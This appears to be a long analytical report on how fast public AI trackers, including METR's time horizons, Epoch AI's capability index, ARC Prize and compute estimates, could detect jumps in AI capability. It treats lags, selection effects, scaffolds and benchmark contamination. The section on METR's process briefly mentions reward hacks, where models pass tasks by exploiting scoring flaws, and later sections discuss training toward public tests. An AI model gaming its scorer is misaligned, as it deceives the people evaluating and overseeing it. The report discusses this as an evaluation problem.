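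The point about shared tasks is a good defense of the ranking but a weaker defense of using the chart to detect capability jumps, because detecting a jump depends on the size of the gap between models. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by about seven hours on the full suite, but by only about two hours if METR leaves out the public tasks.

The long-run trend is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Getting every task's length wrong by the same factor shifts all the horizons equally, so the doubling time stays the same, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For example,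 if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

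Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 on METR's chart may come from measuring progress in minutes. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 about 40, so most of the growth between them happened in a range where extra minutes added little difficulty. Growth beyond 30 minutes is harder to explain this way, because the relationship between task length and difficulty there is close to the one METR assumes.

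### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR estimated how long people would need for these longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

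The longer tasks let METR measure models' capabilities again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reported that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

A 3.6-month doubling time is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so it doesn't suggest a new acceleration. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, growth at that pace would reach 40 hours in about August. A work-week horizon in the autumn is roughly what a reader in the spring should have expected, although the change of suite makes the comparison imprecise.

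The update gives little information about when during the year progress was faster or slower. A model that jumped ahead of the trend in May could have been back near it by November, and the May chart could not have shown the jump.

Models did worse on METR's tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Press accounts differ on how close models came to METR's standard. Faisal wrote that no model met that standard on judgment-heavy work, while Newsroom America reported that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Ratings like these can show that models are improving but not whether the pace has doubled, because nobody knows how far apart the rating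 levels are.

Work like this is also slow to score because someone has to decide whether a research idea was worth pursuing, which may take months. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR has already changed its individual evaluations to reflect this. When METR tested Opus 5.5 before release, it used five tasks related to AI research, including one on rating conceptual arguments, and asked mainly whether the model would greatly speed up AI development at Anthropic.

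OpenAI, too, found that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores to METR's scale were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios compare a forecast on one kind of task with measurements on another, so they don't show that METR's results are wrong. A constant gap also wouldn't hide an acceleration. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, a jump on METR's chart could correspond to a much smaller change in real work.

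### Whether the tests can keep up

The most direct solution is to keep adding longer tasks with measured human times. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculated that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Thirty such tasks with three successful attempts each would cost $720,000, not counting failed attempts. That is about a quarter of the grant behind Epoch AI's data center tracker, so a large funder could afford it. Finding enough testers may be harder. The work would take 14,400 hours, or about seven full-time years, and Lee expects many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

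The longer suite would also become outdated quickly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow from 40 hours to 160 in about seven months. In March, Cotra doubted that METR could build software tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of the year, and guessed that those models' true horizon would exceed 100 hours by then. The November figure of about a work week is well below that guess.

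Estimating task lengths is much cheaper than timing people and perhaps not much less accurate. METR calculated that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4 of a task's true length, compared with a factor of 3 for single timed attempts. The first $8,000 attempt would therefore improve the estimate only modestly, while averaging three attempts would narrow the error to a factor of about 1.8. However, METR could check its estimates only on tasks that people had completed, and estimates for month-long projects could be much worse.

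AI models can also help estimate difficulty. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model to estimate how long each task would take a typical AI researcher without AI assistance. This avoids the cost of human testers, but the resulting horizons aren't directly comparable with METR's, partly because METR let people use AI on some of its tasks.

*BRIDGE* (2026) infers each task's difficulty from which models solve it, much as the ECI does for whole benchmarks, and then uses tasks with known human completion times to convert difficulty into hours. It can therefore cover new benchmarks without new human tests. Like the ECI, it is least reliable on the hardest tasks, partly because few people have completed the longest ones and the conversion to hours has to be extrapolated.

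*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that changing the unit doesn't remove the need for evenly spaced steps, which no existing measure has. METR's staff have suggested that measuring how much AI speeds up people's work may become easier than telling whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours. A speed-up is closer to what employers and governments care about, but it also depends on how people use the model.

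Another option is to give models real work and have people judge the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Models still have room to improve on a test like this, but someone has to judge every result, and Epoch AI would need to repeat the test on later models to measure a trend.

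## How long a result takes to reach the public

METR logs the date it adds each model to its time-horizon chart. For 20 models, the median lag between the developer's release and that date is 15 days, and the range is zero to 183 days.

| Model | Developer | Released | METR's score | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 6 Mar 2025 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Mar 2025 | 23 |
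| o3, o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 Dec 2024 | 27 Jun 2025 | 183 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 Jul 2025 | 20 Jul 2025 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 1 |
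| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 19 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
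| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (limited release) | Anthropic | 7 Apr 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 |

The log lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet under 4 April, but METR had already reported its score in March, in the paper that introduced time horizons, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The log's date for GPT-5 is one day before the release date in Epoch AI's data, so the lag counts as zero.

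The sample is only twenty models and leaves out those that had no score, which makes the typical wait look shorter than it was. After the May 2026 update, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without time horizons. If each took more than 23 days to get a score, including them would raise the median wait to 23 days.

The log also has no entries for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4. A forum user, tdko, wrote that METR had "finally tested" the June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a horizon of only 39 minutes, compared with 90 for o3 and 80 for Opus 4.

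The median wait rose from one day for the 12 models METR scored before December 2025 to about 34 days for the eight it scored afterwards. None of those eight had a score within two weeks.

The delay also varied widely by developer. All seven scores published within a day of release were for OpenAI or Anthropic models, while scores for Google's two models took 55 and 77 days. Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on its index in December 2025, but METR added the model only two days before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Anyone relying on METR's chart alone would have learned of a jump by Google more than two months late.

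### What takes the time

METR's staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, they have to set up access controls and fix problems with an unfamiliar interface. For an open model, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps none of the data, because some of METR's tasks are private.

Evaluators then try the model on a small set of development tasks, choosing a scaffold and adjusting it if the model is failing for reasons unrelated to its ability. A poor scaffold could make a strong model look weak.

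METR's main test consists of roughly 1,000 runs and should take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs fixing, and the staff have to restart. They also check whether the model had a large enough budget of text, and look for reward hacks, in which a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR calculates the result.

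The review can change a result greatly, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so publishing the software's first number to save time would have been a mistake.

The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, so METR can publish a score on release day only if it gets access to the model beforehand, as it did with o3.

The testing steps alone don't explain a wait of 55 or 77 days. METR has limited capacity, prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and skips some models entirely. It was also replacing its task suite in the winter of 2025–26. METR (2026) announced the larger suite on 29 January and added Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 within a week, so METR may have waited for the new tasks before scoring those two models.

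### Faster and slower trackers

Epoch AI can often score a model sooner because its index, the ECI, draws partly on results that other people have already published. Gemini 3 Pro was in its December 2025 data, at most six weeks after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Hong reported later that month that it was one of the top two models on the ECI, a lag of three weeks or less. Both lags are upper limits because the first scores may have appeared earlier.

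Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its time horizons directly from METR, so they appear on Epoch AI's site no sooner than on METR's and don't count as a second measurement.

Artificial Analysis is faster still. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows, up from 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's updated chart, which covered Astra according to Faisal, 72 days later. That was more than six months after the May entry in METR's log, although METR had assessed individual models in between.

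Developers publish their own scores on release day, but these are not independent and may be a poor measure of a jump's size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the hardest tier of the math benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so close to the maximum that a much stronger model would have scored nearly the same.

The UK AI Security Institute has been slower to publish. Its first trends report came out 25 months after it began testing, so some results could have been that old when anyone outside government and the AI companies saw them as part of a trend.

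The delay is longest for Stanford's AI Index, which comes out once a year. Even if it included every result up to the day of publication, models released at random times would appear in it six months later on average. Writing the report adds to the delay.

### Predicting a score before it arrives

People who don't want to wait for METR can estimate a model's time horizon from benchmarks that are already public. In February 2026, one forecaster tried this for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, estimated each model's capability from ten difficult benchmarks, and fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon for eight earlier models.

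The fitted estimate for Opus 4.6 was far above what most people expected, largely because the model scored very well on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster distrusted the estimate and guessed 8.7 hours, while a poll of the forecaster's followers gave 7.9 hours. METR's corrected estimate was about 12 hours, so the two guesses were 28% and 34% too low. Both were inside the 95% interval that Cotra quotes, but the interval was so wide that this proves little.

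The method was quite unstable. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had only one benchmark in common, on which they scored 63% and 65%. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, which changed the estimated difficulty of two other benchmarks. This moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6.

The prediction saved at most two weeks for Opus 4.6. It saved much more for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the revised fit gave an estimate of 11 hours on 20 February, 54 days before METR added the model.

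By autumn, some people were using the ECI to fill the gap in METR's chart. Naam describes a conversion that put the frontier time horizon at 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate on 1 September. Horizons at a 50% success rate are longer, so this estimate is compatible with the work-week figure in November, though the comparison is only a loose check.

Such conversions also depend on which index people use. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. METR's original tasks are mostly about software, so a conversion from the overall score could easily put the wrong model first.

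A more serious problem for detecting jumps is that the conversion assumes a new model's benchmark scores predict its performance on long tasks as well as older models' scores did. If a new training method mainly improved performance on long tasks, the prediction would miss that improvement until METR published its own result.

### From the first score to a detected acceleration

A single score is rarely enough to show that progress has sped up. The total delay is roughly

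total delay = (number of models needed × time between models) + reporting lag

Suppose developers release a new frontier model every six weeks, and the pace of progress doubles from 15 ECI points a year to 30. On average, the first model after the change will score 1.7 points above the old trend, the second 3.5 and the third 5.2.

Individual models also scatter around the trend. The 90% range that Epoch AI gave for the next record-setting model reached 5.4 points above its trend line, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. An analyst who fits a new line from the date of the change can expect the extra slope to exceed its standard error by a factor of

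(1.7 / 3.3) × √(1² + 2² + … + *n*²)

where *n* is the number of models since the change. The factor is about 0.5 with one model and 2.9 with four. If the analyst accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, the results are as follows:

| Models since the change | Chance of detecting the doubling | Days until the result, with a 15-day lag | Days until the result, with a 77-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
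| 1 | 13% | 57 | 119 |
| 2 | 32% | 99 | 161 |
| 3 | 63% | 141 | 203 |
| 4 | 89% | 183 | 245 |
| 5 | 99% | 225 | 287 |

Reaching an 89% chance of detection takes about six months if scores come out after the median lag, and about eight if they take as long as Gemini 3 Pro's did. Most of that time is the wait for new models to be released. Even if every score came out on release day, the fourth model would not arrive until day 168.

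This is much longer than the two to three months that Ho and colleagues reported for their simulations, mostly because the standard of proof here is stricter. If the analyst accepted their average false-alarm rate of 38%, there would be an 81% chance of detection after two models, the second of which comes out after 12 weeks.

Skipping models lengthens the delay. If a tracker scores only every second model, the chance of detection after 24 weeks falls from 89% to 76%, and the next score is another 12 weeks away.

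The calculation favors the analyst by assuming they know the old trend exactly and know when to start looking. Real releases are also less regular. In Epoch AI's data, reasoning models set records on 12 September and 17 December 2024, then on 31 March and 16 April 2025. Those four dates span 216 days, compared with 126 if the releases had been six weeks apart.

Faster testing matters much more for a level jump, since one score may be enough to detect it. A model whose true capability is 8 points above the trend would score above Epoch AI's range about 79% of the time. The public could then learn of the jump 15 days after release with METR's median lag, or 77 days after release with the lag for Gemini 3 Pro. Any time the model spent inside the company before release would add to the delay.

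## Which models, tasks and test conditions get measured

A result published quickly can still mislead if the models, tasks or test conditions behind it aren't typical. This selection effect can hide a capability jump or create the appearance of one when the bias changes from one model to the next. A constant bias does neither, because it moves every point on the trend line by the same amount.

### Which models get a score

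According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score. The rule keeps out unstable scores, but it favors general-purpose models from well-known developers, because more people test them. A specialized model can get a low score despite being very capable in its field, or no score at all. For example, Epoch AI's May 2026 data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, an unreleased system, without a score.

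Selective coverage mostly hides jumps. Between December 2025 and May 2026, METR added eight models to its chart, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so a leap by any other developer, including a Chinese one, would not have appeared there. The omission probably made little difference in this period. Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which come mostly from China, were on average 8 ECI points behind the frontier. That is about six months of progress, so one of them would have needed an exceptional jump to catch up.

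Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. To get a score in one of these fields, a model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks. The rule is reasonable, since results near 0% or 100% contain little information. But in a field with few hard tests, a big enough jump could leave a model without a score. For example, a model that went from 60% to 97% on every math test it took would lose its math score.

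### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers can also influence which version of a model gets a public score. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote: anyone can enter a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of developers could privately test several variants of a model before release and withdraw scores they didn't want to publish. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

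Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the top one is usually the luckiest. Suppose each variant's rating has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent:

| Variants tested | Average inflation of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 3 | 4 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 27 | 10 points |

If a developer tested one variant of its last model and 27 of its next, the new model would appear to gain 10 points without being any better. This false jump would not occur if the developer tested 27 variants both times. When the operators combine the private votes with four times as many votes cast after the release, the inflation falls from 10 points to 2, and if they count only the new votes, it disappears.

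A more lasting distortion comes from training on the site's data. Proprietary models appeared in more of the comparisons, and the operators removed fewer of them, so their developers collected more information about what voters ask and like. Singh and colleagues estimate that even limited extra data can improve performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a set of test questions similar to those on the site. A gain that large could easily be mistaken for a capability jump. Collecting more votes would not correct this mistake, because the model really has become better at winning votes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well the model handles long and consequential tasks.

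The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper's analysis and said any developer could submit more models for testing. Equal access would make the ranking fairer, but picking the best of many variants would still inflate scores.

The uneven sampling can also hide jumps, because a model that appears in fewer comparisons has a less certain rating. None of this directly affects Epoch AI's ECI, which excludes ratings of this type because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

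### What the tests cover

Most capability tests involve code, mathematics or other tasks that a computer can mark automatically. This matters more when models improve unevenly, as GPT-6 Astra did. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee found that Astra led the overall index with 166 and set a record of 170 in math, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162 overall.

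Epoch AI puts the field scores on the same scale as the overall index, so a math score of 170 means Astra does as well on math tests as a model with an overall score of 170 normally would. At the current pace of around 15 points a year, its math is about three months ahead of its overall score.

Astra's overall score of 166 is almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line, so by that score alone, nothing unusual happened. Its math score would be just above the top of the range for the next record-setting model, but math has its own trend, so the comparison is rough.

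A combined index can hide a much larger jump than this. Suppose math makes up a third of the index and all other skills stay on trend. Math would have to jump by about 16 points, or more than a year of normal progress, to lift the overall score by the 5.4 points needed to leave the range.

The same narrow coverage can also make a narrow improvement look like a general jump, because an index made up mostly of tasks with checkable answers will rise even if models improve only at those tasks. The flat result on WeirdML V2 and the weaker results on METR's judgment tasks are consistent with a narrow improvement, but they don't show how much of the measured acceleration was confined to code and math.

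Tests outside these fields sometimes show changes that a standard score would miss. Artificial Analysis runs one that measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. The rate fell from 92% to 51% with Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly, so a tracker that recorded accuracy alone would have understated the improvement. On a test of long office tasks, Astra scored about 90 rating points above GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but Sol still led all models on presentation.

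Developers also choose which results to announce. OpenAI reported no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, according to EconoTimes (2026). Trackers that rely on developers' announcements therefore lack a result in an area that the math and coding tests don't cover. The missing score doesn't prove that Astra did badly.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and then reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

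The scaffolds differ in what the model keeps between the requests testers send it during a game. With the Standard scaffold, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. With the second scaffold, called the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning. When a conversation gets too long, the Provider Adapter condenses it so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results show the effect of the scaffold at each setting:

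| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Someone who tested Astra only at low effort with the Standard scaffold would have seen a score of 17.5% and might have missed the jump. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. When Astra found a solution with both scaffolds, it used 49% less text with the Provider Adapter.

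Both scores are records, and ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". There probably was a real jump on this kind of task, but its apparent size depends on which scores a reader compares. If an earlier model had scored 10% with the Standard scaffold and 40% with the Provider Adapter, Astra's gain would be 53 points with the Standard scaffold and 60 with the Provider Adapter. Comparing the earlier model's Standard score with Astra's Provider Adapter score would give a gain of 90 points.

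The error could be even larger on the scale of a combined index. In the ECI's formula, a rise from 62.7% to 99.9% on a benchmark with a slope of 4 implies a capability gain of 1.6 units, more than the entire 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other benchmarks in the index would reduce the error, but changing the scaffold on several tests at once could still look like an acceleration.

ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its own developer's memory features. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get. OpenAI, for example, introduced Astra along with a feature in its coding agent, Codex, that keeps notes through long sessions and lets the model search earlier parts of them.

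A fixed scaffold is usually better for detecting jumps because it keeps test conditions the same, but it works only as long as it suits new models as well as it suited old ones. If developers increasingly train models to rely on their own memory tools, a fixed scaffold without those tools will hide more and more of the progress.

Comparisons with people depend on conditions too. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels. In a third setup, Astra could also write and run code, which it used to build maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

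The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize published both scores on the day Astra launched. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher one, and the company later revised five of the figures it had published.

### Training toward well-known tests

Developers can train a model on a test's questions, or on very similar ones, if the questions are public. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* examined 47 benchmarks that frontier developers cite and classed 33 as fully open. Only 13 had hidden questions or used new ones.

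Training of this kind creates a false jump if developers suddenly do more of it, because scores rise faster than the wider ability the test is meant to measure. It can also hide a later jump by pushing scores so close to the maximum that they have little room to rise.

A model can score much higher on familiar questions than on new ones. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have scored higher on the original partly because it remembered known flaws, and partly because the rebuilt version's questions may be harder. Results for older models on both versions would help separate these two effects.

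#### Open models on public and private tests

The best evidence on how much it matters whether a benchmark is public comes from comparing open and closed models. Researchers who run one of the private tests collected scores on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, they set a series of thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open model reaching it. For example, if o1-preview was the first closed model to cross a threshold and DeepSeek's R1 was the first open one, the lag is 4.3 months.

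By spring 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. At the midpoints of those ranges, the public benchmarks understated the gap by 44%. Epoch AI's estimate from the ECI is close to the public figure, with an average lag of four months, or six if an open model has to outscore a closed one rather than score too close to call. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low for the same reason, and also because leading companies don't always release their best models.

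An obvious explanation is that developers of open models train harder for public tests. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but calls it naive to credit their results to that alone. The comparison also has several weaknesses:

- Developers reported many of the public scores themselves, under varying conditions, while independent testers ran most of the private tests. The difference between the two groups may partly reflect who did the testing.
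- Some private tests aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath questions, and ARC Prize has to send its questions through the companies' own systems. Both could raise closed models' scores and exaggerate the gap.
- To protect private questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies. A faulty setup there would lower the open models' scores.
- Few benchmarks cover every important model. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which results to keep and overruled it in some cases.

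Private tests don't always put open models far behind. Vals AI tests models on private questions about law, finance, healthcare and other fields. Gradient, another AI company, reports that the open model Kimi K3 ranks third on Vals AI's overall index, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. So the subject of the test probably matters as well.

Public tests could show a false jump at the frontier if a developer starts training toward them more aggressively than before. Its next model would score higher than its last on public tests but about the same on private ones.

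### What trackers do about it

Epoch AI guards against selective reporting mainly by running some benchmarks itself and taking others from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they favor the developer. It acknowledges that developers can optimize for certain tests, and that the ECI then overestimates their models. Ho and colleagues found a small difference, 0.12 units, between benchmarks that developers report and those they don't. This is moderately reassuring, but 0.12 units equals two to three months of progress at the average pace, so the check doesn't rule out a bias big enough to matter.

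METR protects its estimates by using private tasks and adjusting the scaffold for each model. Even so, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 drops sharply without the public tasks, which shows how much a result depends on which tasks METR includes.

Using the same scaffold for every model is difficult. Gradient praises Artificial Analysis for running everything through one open-source agent, Stirrup. But in September 2026, Artificial Analysis also compared Astra with Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That comparison helps customers choose a product, but it measures the agent as well as the model.

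ARC Prize now reports results from both of its scaffolds and labels each one. Readers can therefore compare models tested with the same scaffold, though a developer can still quote only the higher score.

Running public and private tests side by side may be the most useful safeguard, because each is a check on the other. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025 and widened afterwards on both the public and the private benchmarks. The two groups share no benchmarks, so this is decent evidence that public tests can get the direction of a change right even when they get its size wrong. But the comparison has only about 110 data points over several years, which is too few to check whether public tests would show a sudden jump in the right month.

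## What compute trackers can and cannot foresee

AI developers have to assemble computing power before they can train a model. They order chips and build data centers months or years ahead, and much of this activity is visible from outside. In principle, people who track it could see a capability jump coming before any benchmark score appears.

How much warning governments would get depends on what drives progress. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) separates compute from know-how, meaning better ways to design and train models. Chip factories, grid connections and power plants can take years to build, so progress that came mainly from compute would be fairly easy to anticipate. Progress from know-how doesn't depend on such construction and could leave governments little time to react.

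### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers often don't report how much compute they used, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilization

Or they can start from the model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, often around 40%. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes per token, about two to make a prediction and about four to correct the parameter. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count.

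Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, has made guesses about the Claude Opus 4 series that fit both formulas. He revised them in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) after Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models had used less compute than people thought. The hardware calculation below assumes an 87-day run at 40% utilization, figures Nesov did not give.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
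|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips, or equivalent | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Peak operations per second, per chip | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| **Compute, from the hardware** | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| **Compute, from the model** | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The two formulas agree closely, but this is not independent confirmation, because Nesov had no published figures for the chips, parameters or data and chose values that fit together, partly by working out what model size would give Anthropic plausible profit margins. Halving the number of chips and using a number format that runs at half the speed cut the estimate by a factor of four.

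Errors in the inputs multiply. If the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilization were each off by a factor of 2, the compute estimate would typically be off by a factor of about 3 if the errors were independent, and by a factor of 8 if they all went in the same direction. Ritchie and colleagues warn that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

Many models have no estimate at all. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that half the models are missing from a chart based on Epoch AI's data because researchers can't make even a crude guess. The missing models include almost every leading model of the past year.

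### Tracking chips and data centers

Hardware is easier to follow than individual training runs. Chipmakers report their revenue, and dividing it by typical prices gives a rough count of the chips they sold. Finding out who uses the chips is harder, because cloud companies buy them and rent them to AI developers.

Data centers are large, and their owners need permits to build them. Satellite images show when construction starts and when the cooling equipment arrives. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate a building's power capacity from the number and size of its cooling units. Permits for backup generators sometimes reveal the planned capacity even earlier.

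Suppose an analyst concludes that a new building will have 100 megawatts of power. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of cooling and networking, the building would hold about 71,000 chips. In 90 days at 40% utilization, those chips could perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit format, three times Nesov's revised figure for Opus 4. The public could know perhaps a year ahead that a training run of this size would be possible, but not whether the owner would do one, train several smaller models or rent the chips to other companies.

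### Forecasts from compute

There seems to be no public case of someone using chip orders or construction to correctly predict both when a capability jump would happen and how large it would be.

Epoch AI forecast by extrapolation that about 30 notable models would have used more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast covers only models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, and many estimates are missing. A low count in January 2027 could therefore mean that training runs grew more slowly than expected, or just that companies disclosed less.

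The forecast also concerns compute and not capability, which can come apart. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data it scores 138.7 on the ECI, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but 3.5 points less than o1, which had come out two months earlier. Anyone who expected the largest training run so far to produce a jump at the frontier would have raised a false alarm. (xAI also offered a reasoning mode, which that score may not reflect.)

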